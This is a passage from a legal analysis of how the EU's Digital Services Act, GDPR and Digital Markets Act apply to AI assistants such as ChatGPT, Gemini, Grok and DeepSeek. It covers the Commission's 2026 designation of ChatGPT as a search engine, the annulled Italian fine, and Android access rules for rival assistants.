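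In Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi add an argument from the Commission's own practice. When the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, it decided who counted as the service's "provider" by substance rather than form, and they argue that the same method would favour treating chatbots as search engines. They also argue from economic harm, citing research that people click through to sources 95.7% less often from chatbots than from traditional search. Harm to publishers matters for policy but has little bearing on classification, because designation depends on the definition and the number of users. It becomes relevant after designation, when the company has to assess its risks.

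The main objection is that an assistant does more than search. Joan Barata, a specialist in freedom of expression, told Tech Policy Press (*EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*) that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. He would distinguish tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborated answers, even if those answers draw on a search. Barata also expected problems with the rules on content policies, because chatbot developers implement many of their policies through technical means instead of writing them down as rules. Mast agrees that some provisions fit chatbots badly, since the DSA is designed for services that spread other people's content.

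These objections are convincing about how hard the rules will be to apply, but less convincing as arguments that ChatGPT is not a search engine when it searches. Article 3(j) does not exclude a service for doing more with the results than listing them. The objections do suggest a limit, since an answer written without a search is not a search result.

Lorente and Gardhouse reject even that limit. They argue that training a model on much of the internet resembles building an index, because the model can then answer questions from what it has stored. The comparison has some basis, since the DSA's definition of an active user of a search engine refers to information "indexed and presented" on its interface. But a model without web access does not search any websites, and Recital 119 concerns chatbots that do. On their reading, even a model running on an offline laptop would perform the function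 of a search engine, which stretches the term too far.

The EU could also have called ChatGPT a platform. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argued that this label would have given OpenAI a liability shield. Platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload, and applying it to a chatbot would imply that the model's output belongs to someone else. The concern is reasonable but overstated. Under the DSA, the protection comes from hosting, not from designation as a very large platform, and it covers only information that users provide. OpenAI could perhaps use it for the instructions in a user's custom GPT, but would have difficulty using it for text its own model wrote. The search engine label doesn't rule out the protection either, because it may also be available to search engines if they are hosts, as Lorente and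 Gardhouse believe.

### How the Commission designated ChatGPT

OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, both OpenAI and the Commission have treated the service as subject to the general duties of search engines since that year. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its search feature had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September. That was well over twice the threshold, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that officials were considering a designation.

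This took ten months. The Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. At the end of July, Stan reported in *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU's strictest platform rules* (2026) that the decision could come as soon as August. Meanwhile, the figure had risen to 159.1 million for the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026).

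If the Commission had kept to its plan, the additional duties would have applied from the end of July 2026 at the latest. Because of the delay, OpenAI did not have to assess the risks under the DSA before it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European markets on 24 August, a week before the designation.

The decision came on 31 August, when the European Commission also designated Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as platforms. In its press release, the Commission briefly explained that ChatGPT is an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. Mast noted two days later that the Commission had not published the decision itself, and he took the word "hybrid" as a sign that officials had found the classification difficult.

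OpenAI did not contest its designation, unlike Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando, which challenged theirs before the EU's General Court and lost in 2025. In a statement to PYMNTS, quoted in *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, OpenAI accepted that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA" and said it was preparing to comply. The statement concerns ChatGPT search, not ChatGPT as a whole.

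The additional duties start four months after OpenAI receives the designation decision. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as "by January 2027", and Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* also uses January. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, which is wrong. PPC Land gave the end of December, which would be right only if OpenAI received the decision on 31 August itself, so January 2027 is the safer date. In December 2026, the strictest duties do not yet bind OpenAI. Mast points out that missing the deadline brings no automatic sanction, so the Commission would have to take action.

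### Search, chat and "related systems"

The 159.1 million figure counts only people who use ChatGPT's search. OpenAI confirmed to the news site Euractiv that its EU figures exclude every other use of ChatGPT, as PYMNTS reported. Vermeulen and Lemoine call these users only a slice of ChatGPT's user base in the EU. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 press report that 46% of prompts lead to a search, but that figure is old and comes from a single article, so it is only a rough guide.

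It is therefore unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore noted that the Commission named "ChatGPT" without specifying whether the DSA's strictest rules would apply to the search features or to the whole service. Suppose a user asks which painkillers are available without a prescription in Spain, and ChatGPT searches the web. The user then asks how many tablets are safe with wine, and the model answers from its training. On a narrow reading, the designation covers only the first answer, although the second is more likely to hurt someone.

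The term "hybrid service" does not resolve this, partly because people use it in two senses. The Commission means a service that combines conversation with search. Lorente and Gardhouse mean one that combines a search engine with a platform, and they want OpenAI to assess the risks of both. Because the Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, several duties that Articles 25 to 28 place on online platforms do not apply to it, including the ban on deceptive interface design and the duty to ensure a high level of safety for minors. The ban on advertising to minors based on profiling also covers only platforms, so it applies to Reddit and Roblox but not to ChatGPT, although PPC Land discusses it as if it applied to all three services designated that day. OpenAI will have to deal with risks to minors through its general risk assessment.

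Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that chat could be included through Article 34(1), which requires a designated company to assess the risks that stem from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems". They think there is a case that the chat function is such a system. ChatGPT's design supports this argument. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that users no longer need to select a search mode, because ChatGPT determines when a query needs the live web. The same model writes answers with and without web search, in the same window. The Commission has also announced that it will have investigative powers over "any related system".

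There are good reasons to doubt that chat is a related system of the search service. The term would most naturally mean something that helps run the designated service, such as the software that ranks sources or selects advertisements. Chat is a separate service that existed before search did. Earlier designations also suggest a narrower reading. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking functions, not its messages, and it designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of Channels, a broadcasting feature with 51.7 million monthly users. If everything in the same app were a related system, private messages on WhatsApp would be one too. The user threshold would also lose much of its purpose if a company's search feature could bring all its other features under the strictest duties.

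The comparison with WhatsApp is limited, though, because channels and private messages are separate parts of the app, and people write both. With ChatGPT, the same model, memory and safety filters shape every answer, whether or not it follows a search. It is hard to see how OpenAI could assess the risks of its search answers without assessing these. The more convincing view is that the model and its filters are related systems, but that a conversation that never leads to a search is probably not part of the designated service. Vermeulen and Lemoine similarly argue, as a fallback, that even if chat itself is not covered, Article 34 allows scrutiny of how the model's design and training affect the information it gives people.

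This compromise would make plain chat somewhat safer, since a better filter would protect all users. It would be less useful for gathering evidence, because OpenAI could argue that it need not hand over data on conversations without a search, where most of the harm in private chats occurs. The Commission or the EU courts will have to settle the question.

### What the designation allows the Commission to do

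The systemic risks that Article 34 of the DSA covers fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- effects on fundamental rights, including media pluralism;
- effects on elections, public debate and public security;
- effects on public health, minors, gender-based violence and people's physical and mental well-being.

The last group makes the DSA relevant to harms that the AI Act's rules for models barely cover, such as an assistant making many of its users more isolated. Slaughter and May explain that OpenAI must assess these risks every year and before it adds a function likely to have a critical impact on them. Traditional services change relatively slowly, but AI developers release new models every few months, and there is little guidance on when an update requires a new assessment.

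Under Article 35, the company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. It chooses the measures, and the Commission can object to them. For an assistant, they could include training the model differently, limiting its memory or checking users' ages. Mast notes that AI developers already study their products' behaviour in laboratory experiments, but he wants the assessment to also consider how people in the EU use them.

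Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays its own auditor, a weakness that Olaizola Rosenblat also mentions. The auditor can still find that the company has failed to comply, and the Commission receives the report. The public has to wait longer, because Article 42 gives the company up to three months after it receives the audit report to publish its risk assessment. OpenAI's first assessment might not be public until early 2028.

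Under Article 40, the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator can demand the data they need to check compliance. Researchers can apply to the coordinator of the company's country, in OpenAI's case Coimisiún na Meán, for data that would help them study systemic risks or the company's measures against them. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated systems, is already using this route to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google Search harm media pluralism by taking visitors from news sites. Researchers without this approval have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. This is valuable on a social network, where posts are public, but ChatGPT has little such data because nearly everything on it happens in private. By the end of 2025, the German coordinator had received only eight applications for approved access, and researchers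 had withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land.

Article 38 is also awkward to apply to an assistant. It requires providers to offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling for each recommender system, the software that selects and ranks content. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks that switching off memory and using a temporary chat might satisfy this. But even then, a person may mention a job, an illness and a political opinion in a single conversation, and the assistant can use all of them in its next answer.

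Article 39 requires a public repository of advertisements, which must include the main criteria used to target particular groups of users. Advertisers on ChatGPT supply "context hints", which describe the conversations they want their ads to appear beside. Publishing these hints would show, for example, whether a company can ask to advertise beside a conversation about symptoms. Olaizola Rosenblat expects that OpenAI may resist publishing them because they describe conversations, while Article 39 refers to groups of people.

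To enforce these obligations, the Commission can demand information, inspect premises, require explanations of algorithms and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It can therefore inspect OpenAI's Dublin offices in a DSA case, a power the AI Act does not give it in a case about the model. Its record suggests that it will be thorough but slow. In May 2026, two years after designating the shopping platform Temu, it fined the company €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. The DSA sets no deadline for such proceedings, and if a case against OpenAI took as long as Temu's, a decision would be very unlikely before the second half of 2028.

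### Other assistants and the ones below the threshold

When the Commission published its list on 31 August, the search engine category contained Google Search, with 364 million monthly users, Bing, with 119 million, and ChatGPT. No other stand-alone assistant was on the list. Mast expects chatbots with comparable search functions to follow once they have enough users. Gemini's app is an obvious candidate because it can search the web. Whether it qualifies depends on its number of EU users. The provider has to publish this number every six months, but only if it accepts that the service is a search engine or platform. The Commission can also use other information, so a company cannot avoid designation by publishing nothing.

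Some assistants come under the DSA's strictest rules because they are part of a service the Commission has already designated. The Commission indicated in October 2025 that this could apply to large AI models, Agence Europe reported. The AI summaries in Google Search are the clearest example. Grok's public replies on X are another, and the Commission opened an investigation into them in January 2026. Meta AI in WhatsApp is a less clear case, because the Commission designated WhatsApp for Channels, while people mostly use the assistant alongside their private messages. Whether Meta must assess the assistant's risks depends on the same question about related systems that arises for ChatGPT's chat function.

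Every other assistant that counts as an intermediary comes under the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where its provider has its main establishment. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a legal representative, and the representative's country is then responsible. A firm with users in twenty countries therefore has one main supervisor, unlike under the AI Act. The coordinator has few rules to enforce, and none of them requires a provider to look for risks. All intermediaries need a contact point and clear terms of use, and all but small firms must report annually on how they moderate content. Hosts must also let people report illegal content and give reasons when they remove something.

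Little of the Act applies to the companion app, which does not search the web or publish its users' conversations and so is at most a host. Hosts must provide a mechanism for reporting illegal content, but this is of little use when only the user sees the content. If the firm allowed users to publish the characters they create, the app would become an online platform and would have to protect minors. But firms with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover of no more than €10 million are exempt from that duty too.

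Article 18 could still matter, and it has no exemption for small firms. It requires a host that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities. If stored conversations make the companion firm a host, it would have to report a user who described a plan to kill a relative, provided someone at the firm knew about the conversation. The article concerns criminal offences, so it would not normally apply to a user who described a plan to end their own life.

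## The GDPR: finding the data protection authority that leads

The GDPR applies to an assistant from its first user, because it has no size threshold and does not depend on designation. It covers any processing of information about an identifiable person, which nearly always includes a conversation on a logged-in account. The companion app therefore has much the same GDPR duties as ChatGPT, although it has few duties under the AI Act and the DSA. Which authority supervises the app depends on which company is responsible for the data and where in the EU that company makes its decisions.

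### The controller

The GDPR calls the responsible organisation the "controller", meaning the one that decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles data only on a controller's instructions. These roles do not match those in the AI Act. A school that gives pupils ChatGPT accounts is only a deployer under the AI Act, but it is normally a controller under the GDPR, and OpenAI may be its processor. When an adult uses ChatGPT at home, OpenAI is the controller. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so the user is not a controller even if she pastes in a letter about her brother's illness.

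One assistant can have several controllers. The companion firm decides what its app remembers, so it is the controller for the conversations. Its supplier is a processor as long as it only generates replies. If the supplier keeps the conversations to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that use. It is also the controller for any personal data it collected from the web for training, including data about people who have never heard of the app. Complaints about the same app can therefore go to authorities in different countries.

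### The one-stop shop

Under Article 55 of the GDPR, each national data protection authority acts on its own territory. Article 56 adds a rule, known as the one-stop shop, for cross-border cases. If a company's processing substantially affects people in more than one member state, the authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment leads. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office makes the decisions about personal data.

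The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is often the lead authority because Meta, Google and Apple have their European headquarters in Ireland, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). OpenAI and X also have their EU companies in Dublin, so the DPC leads for ChatGPT and Grok as well as Gemini and Meta AI. If the companion firm's only office is in Lisbon, the Portuguese authority leads for its users in all twenty countries.

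Under Article 60, the lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities and can settle the dispute with a binding decision. Authorities in other countries can therefore influence an Irish decision, but only after the Irish authority has drafted it.

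Other authorities can also act themselves in a few situations:

- Under Article 56(2), an authority can handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its own country or substantially affects people only there, if the lead authority does not take the case over.
- Under Article 66, an authority can adopt urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. It can also ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or binding decision if it thinks final measures are needed.
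- If the lead authority decides not to handle a case, the authority that raised it can do so.

People can complain to the authority where they live, whichever authority leads. Authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can also restrict or ban the data processing, which for an assistant can mean taking it off the market.

A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority. Every national authority can proceed against it separately, and so can the authorities of Germany's sixteen states. The company normally has to appoint a representative in the EU, but the representative does not count as an establishment and, unlike under the DSA, does not give the company a single main supervisor. A company that runs an assistant entirely from outside the EU can therefore open an office in Dublin and face one authority instead of dozens.

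### Italy's case against ChatGPT

OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment when ChatGPT became popular. On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed payment details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began an investigation, and on 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to its final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante acted not only because of the bug but also because it suspected that OpenAI had no legal ground for training on personal data, gave people too little information, produced false statements about them and did not check users' ages.

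On 11 April the Garante suspended the block, subject to nine conditions. OpenAI had to publish a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and offer a way to correct false statements or, if that was technically impossible, delete the data. It also had to ask users their age, submit a plan for proper age verification and run an information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had acted on the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. For false statements, OpenAI had only set up a channel for correction requests and promised further research.

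The fine came on 2 November 2024 and totalled €15 million, about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover. The Garante divided it as follows:

| Breach | Articles | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No proven legal ground for training before launch, poor information, no age checks | 5, 6, 12, 13, 24 and 25(1) | €9 million |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach | 33 | €320,000 |
| Failure to carry out the information campaign as ordered | 83(5)(e) | €5.68 million |

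More than a third of the fine was for a poorly run publicity campaign. OpenAI had placed an interview and newspaper notices without first agreeing their content with the Garante, which considered them inadequate. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign.

By then OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary, set up in March 2023, which the DPC recognised as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante tried to respect this by dividing the case. It kept the breaches it considered finished before that date and sent the question of inaccurate statements to the DPC because it considered that breach to be continuing.

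On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had no longer been competent to make it. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company acquires an EU establishment before a final decision. The Garante argued that the opinion was about continuing breaches, since the EDPB had written that the issue mainly concerned them. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". It also objected that the Garante's approach would require an authority to decide whether a breach had ended, a question of substance, before anyone knew whether it could hear the case. The court did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

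*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, presumes that Ireland will now deal with the alleged breaches. In *Establish, Then Escape* (2026), Christakis and Monga doubt that it can. They argue that a lead authority's competence comes from a company's establishment in its country, and that OpenAI's conduct in 2022 and early 2023 predates its Irish establishment. If they are right, Ireland cannot act and the ruling excludes every other authority, so nobody can punish what happened at the launch.

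The court's rule gives more certainty, since a date is easier to establish than the end of a breach. But the rule comes from a 2019 opinion that, as the court acknowledged, is not a primary source of EU law, and it allows a company to change its supervisor in the middle of a case. Under the opinion, the new lead authority should continue the proceedings, so the enforcement vacuum is a risk rather than an established result. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the GDPR gives Ireland that power.

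Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened inquiries into ChatGPT in 2023, and the EDPB set up a task force. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), none of these authorities had published a final decision about the launch by March 2026, although a representative of one had said its decision would appear "imminently".

### DeepSeek and the Berlin authority's notice

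DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant that millions of people downloaded within days in January 2025, is still in the position OpenAI was in before 2024. It has no EU establishment, and about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel, according to Christakis and Monga. The Garante (2026) reports that it began 2025 by restricting two Chinese companies' use of Italian users' data through DeepSeek. That order was still in force in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum calls it the most visible example of enforcement that works without a fine, because it effectively excluded the service from the Italian market.

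Such an order is difficult to enforce against a company that does not cooperate, as a case in Germany illustrates. In May 2025 the Berlin data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to stop its unlawful transfers of German users' data to China or withdraw its app from German app stores. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under Article 16 of the DSA, which lets anyone notify a hosting service of illegal material. Apple and Google had to assess the notice carefully and promptly, but they did not have to agree with it.

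The Berlin authority's approach is inventive because it puts pressure on two companies with offices in the EU instead of one in China. But its reach is limited, because removing an app does not block the website, and DeepSeek also publishes models that anyone can download. A German firm that runs one of these models on its own servers is itself the controller, and the authority can supervise it in the ordinary way.

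Under the Rome court's reasoning, if DeepSeek opened an EU office and had it recognised before the national authorities reached their decisions, those authorities would all have to transfer their cases. Many of DeepSeek's users would gain a single authority able to deal with the company, but the investigations already under way could be delayed by months or years.

### Training AI on people's posts

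In 2024, Meta planned to train its AI on what adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that requires the company to weigh its interest against those of the people affected, but not to get their consent. In June 2024, after discussions with the DPC, Meta paused the plan in the EU. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, measures to remove identifying details, and filters on its AI's output, the Cross-Border Data Forum reports.

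A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia went to court to stop Meta's AI training. On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction. It accepted Meta's legitimate interest, noting that the company used only public posts and that people could object or make their posts private. The court agreed with the DPC's approach, but it ruled in summary proceedings, so the decision carries less authority than a full judgment would. The Hamburg data protection authority had considered an urgent procedure against Meta under Article 66, but dropped the idea days after the ruling.

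In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, and the case ended in September when X agreed to stop permanently. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used this power against an AI developer before. Neither case produced a fine or a precedent on what the GDPR requires, but both changed what the companies did, probably sooner than a fine would have.

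These disputes are mainly about people's control over their own words, so they say little about safety as such.

### False statements about real people

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 gives people the right to have errors corrected. Language models can produce false statements about real people because they compose text from statistical patterns instead of looking up a record. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to the Polish authority in 2023 about invented details of his life. In April 2024 the campaign group noyb filed a complaint in Austria about a wrong date of birth. In March 2025 it filed another in Norway for a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered two of his children.

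The Norwegian complaint shows that accuracy can be a safety question, since a neighbour or employer who believed such a story could do the man serious harm. Inaccuracies are also hard to correct because a model, unlike a database, has no single entry to change. OpenAI can block certain outputs about a person, but the association may remain in the model. The authorities have not yet publicly decided whether a filter satisfies the right to correction, or whether a warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes helps meet the duty of accuracy. The Garante referred this issue to Ireland in 2024.

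### Does a model contain personal data?

Whether an AI model counts as anonymous decides how far an authority can follow a problem from the conversation into the model. The DPC asked the EDPB for a common position in September 2024, and *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) followed in December. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about a person, or of obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Authorities have to judge this case by case from the developer's documents.

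The Board also accepted that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model, if the company passes a test with three steps:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing an assistant to help users can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary, so no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest. What they could reasonably expect matters here, as do safeguards beyond those the GDPR already requires.

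If a company trained its model unlawfully, the consequences depend on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, the EDPB expects another firm that uses the model, such as the companion firm, to check, in proportion to the risks, that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The firm should consider, among other things, whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The annulment in Rome has removed the only such finding about ChatGPT's launch, and a small firm has few other ways to check its supplier's training data. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training does not affect its later use, although the GDPR still covers the new conversations.

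The Opinion gave little guidance on sensitive data, such as information about health or sexuality, which a developer collects in large quantities when it copies much of the web. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted as a draft on 7 July, cover such data. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026) explains that collecting it incidentally is not automatically unlawful, but the developer must have concrete safeguards before, during and after training. These include filtering, published lists of the sites it copies, ways to opt out, and measures to keep the model from memorising individuals' data. Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

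The draft also acknowledges that developers cannot easily make a model unlearn what it has learned, a point that National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) highlights. An order to delete data therefore works much better on a chat history than on a trained model, which gives authorities a good reason to intervene before training, as the DPC did with Meta.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

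On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed two linked laws under the name Digital Omnibus (Technology's Legal Edge, *Digital autofocus*, 2025). The one on the AI Act became law in July 2026. The other, on data and privacy, would amend the GDPR but was still a proposal that month (Slaughter and May, *Caught in the web*, 2026). The existing GDPR applies until Parliament and the Council adopt the amendments.

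The proposal would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a possible ground for developing and operating AI, and would create a legal ground for sensitive data that remains in a model despite the developer's safeguards. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, making it depend more on whether the particular company can identify the person. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the aim of simplification but raised key concerns (EDPB, *115th Plenary meeting*, 2026). They urged legislators not to adopt the new definition.

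For assistants, the definition of personal data matters more than the legal grounds for processing it. The Board already accepts that legitimate interest can cover AI training, so writing this into the law would mostly add certainty. A narrower definition could take some data out of the GDPR, which would end the authorities' power to ask questions about that data.

### Which safety questions the GDPR has reached

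Age checks are the clearest case of a data protection authority acting on a concern about content. In 2023 the Garante objected that children could receive answers unsuited to their stage of development. Its legal argument was that OpenAI processed children's data without appropriate protective measures, contrary to Articles 24 and 25. In response, OpenAI added a form asking users for their date of birth, which a twelve-year-old can easily falsify. In September 2023 it chose another company, Yoti, to verify ages through identity documents or estimate them from a selfie. The annulment removed the formal finding, but OpenAI had already added the age checks. The Board was still drafting its guidelines on children's rights in June 2026, according to its minutes (EDPB, 2026).

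The duty of accuracy covers false statements about identifiable people, but not an assistant's false statement that two medicines are safe together, which could be more dangerous. The Garante went furthest in applying the duty. It made a means of correcting false statements about people a condition for lifting its 2023 block, but left Ireland to decide whether the duty had been breached.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before risky processing. It could matter more for new features, because an authority can enforce it without proving that anyone was harmed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and dated the first draft of its assessment 24 February 2023. The Garante used these dates as evidence that OpenAI had not settled its legal basis in time, but did not charge it with breaching Article 35. Ireland's inquiry into Grok, which also covers the impact assessment, may be a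 better test. No authority has yet established how thoroughly a company must assess a new assistant feature before releasing it.

One useful test of the GDPR's limits is whether a harm depends on information about a person. When a companion app exploits its memory of a user's depression, the harm depends on that information, so the data protection authority can examine the memory, the purpose and the legal ground. If an assistant explains to anyone who asks how to make a poison, the answer is equally dangerous whether or not the assistant has information about the person asking. The GDPR has no rule against giving such an answer, though the authority could still inspect how the company stores the conversation.

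## The Digital Markets Act: when an assistant belongs to a gatekeeper

The GDPR applies to the companion firm as much as to Google, but the DMA applies only to gatekeepers. In April 2026 there were seven: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026), its first review of the DMA, lists the 23 core platform services for which the Commission had designated them. The list includes Google Search, WhatsApp and the Android, iOS and Windows operating systems, but no virtual assistant. Neither OpenAI nor the group that owns X is a gatekeeper, so neither has a gatekeeper's duties for ChatGPT or Grok.

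The DMA can affect an assistant in two ways. The Commission can designate the assistant itself as a core platform service, which it has not yet done. Or a gatekeeper can build its assistant into a service the Commission has already designated, as Google does with Gemini on Android. Google's duties for Android then limit how far it can favour Gemini over other assistants.

### Designating an assistant

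Two of the DMA's categories could fit an AI assistant. One is virtual assistants, which covers software that gives access to other services or controls devices. This includes a chatbot that books taxis or turns on lights, but not one that only answers questions. Assistants have moved closer to this definition as developers have connected them to other companies' services.

The other category is online search engines. The DMA takes its definition from a 2019 EU regulation on how platforms treat businesses. That definition resembles the DSA's but refers to a "digital service" instead of an "intermediary service", so the dispute about whether a chatbot is an intermediary does not arise under the DMA.

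Article 3 of the DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its annual EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last one, and it provides the same service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly end users in the EU and at least 10,000 yearly business users established there.
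- The service reached both user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

A company that meets the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can argue that its service is not an important gateway even though it meets the thresholds. In February 2024 the Commission accepted such arguments for Microsoft's search engine Bing. The Commission can also designate a company that does not meet the thresholds, but only after a market investigation, which should take about a year. A newly designated gatekeeper has six months to comply.

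These rules help explain why no assistant is on the list. Under the DMA, a virtual assistant's business users are the developers who offer an application for it or make their own software accessible through it, not companies whose staff merely use it. An assistant could have 100 million users in the EU and still miss the business-user threshold because too few European developers have connected their services to it.

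The three-year condition matters more for search. ChatGPT has 159.1 million search users, well above the threshold, and investors have valued OpenAI at far more than €75 billion. But ChatGPT has searched the web only since October 2024, so 2025 is its first full year and the presumption is unlikely to apply before 2028.

According to the European Commission's *DMA Review*, the Commission also has to decide whether Gemini is distinct from the services it has already designated, and designation often depends on that.

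Designation would add several duties. When people first used a designated assistant, Google might have to show them a choice of other assistants, as it already does for browsers and search engines. The DMA's ban on gatekeepers favouring their own services in rankings covers virtual assistants, so if Gemini were designated, it could not list Google's own hotel offers first without good reason. Users would also have a right to move their data to another service.

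### The 2026 review

The review, published on 28 April 2026, concluded that the DMA "remains fit for purpose" and did not need revision. The Commission left the designation criteria unchanged and did not propose a new category for AI. It committed to assess whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants and to consider whether gatekeepers' duties need updating for AI, but the review set no deadline for either.

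Many respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted more, including a wider scope to cover AI. Their case is strongest for general-purpose models, because the DMA's list has no category for them, although thousands of businesses may come to depend on a few suppliers. If the companion firm's supplier doubled its prices or kept its best model for its own products, the DMA would offer no remedy unless the supplier fell into another category, such as cloud computing.

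The Commission replied that it had only two years of evidence, that other laws also apply to AI, and that it could use competition law against new practices. It has done so over rival chatbots' access to WhatsApp. Parliament and the Council would also have to pass a law to create a new category, whereas the Commission can designate a virtual assistant itself. Rushing could also harm competition, because OpenAI is one of the few companies in a position to challenge Google in search, and gatekeeper duties could slow it down.

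The case for a new category for assistants is weak, because the existing definition fits the products most likely to become gateways, those that choose and operate other services for their users. There is a gap for model suppliers, but it concerns businesses' bargaining power more than the safety of the people who use their products.

### An assistant inside a designated service

Gatekeepers already have duties that affect their assistants. They must get users' consent before combining personal data from a designated service with data from their other services. The Commission says it has focused on this rule in discussions with gatekeepers about training AI models and giving those models current information for their answers. Gatekeepers must also let people remove preinstalled apps and change default settings, with narrow exceptions.

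On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in Google Search and €430 million for restricting how businesses on Google Play could direct customers to other offers (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Neither fine was about Gemini, but the ban on self-preferencing would also apply if Google used its search page to favour its own AI services.

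Article 6(7) contains the duty that has affected assistants most directly. A gatekeeper that controls an operating system must give other companies free and effective access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. Gemini can read an Android phone's screen and operate its apps, while other assistants mostly cannot. The Commission can "specify" how a gatekeeper must comply with such a duty without first finding a breach. It opened proceedings to do this for Android in January 2026 and adopted a binding decision on 16 July.

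### What rival assistants will get on Android

The decision covers 11 features. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on Android groups them into ways of starting an assistant, access to context, actions, and use of the phone's resources. For five of them, Google may require an assistant to obtain a certificate before it gets access.

| Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Certificate |
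|---|---|---|
| Home button or navigation handle | Start when the user presses and holds it | No |
| Wake word | Start when the user says its name, even if the screen is off | No |
| App data stored on the phone | Search data from many apps in one place | Possible |
| Context-aware intelligence | Follow what the user is doing and make suggestions unprompted | Possible |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
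| Structured integration | Carry out tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Possible |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in the background, imitating a user | Possible |
| System integration | Change settings, such as brightness or Bluetooth | Possible |
| Preinstalled models | Use the models on the phone, including Gemini Nano, as well as Google's services can | No |
| Its own models | Run them on the phone under the same conditions as Google's | No |
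| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

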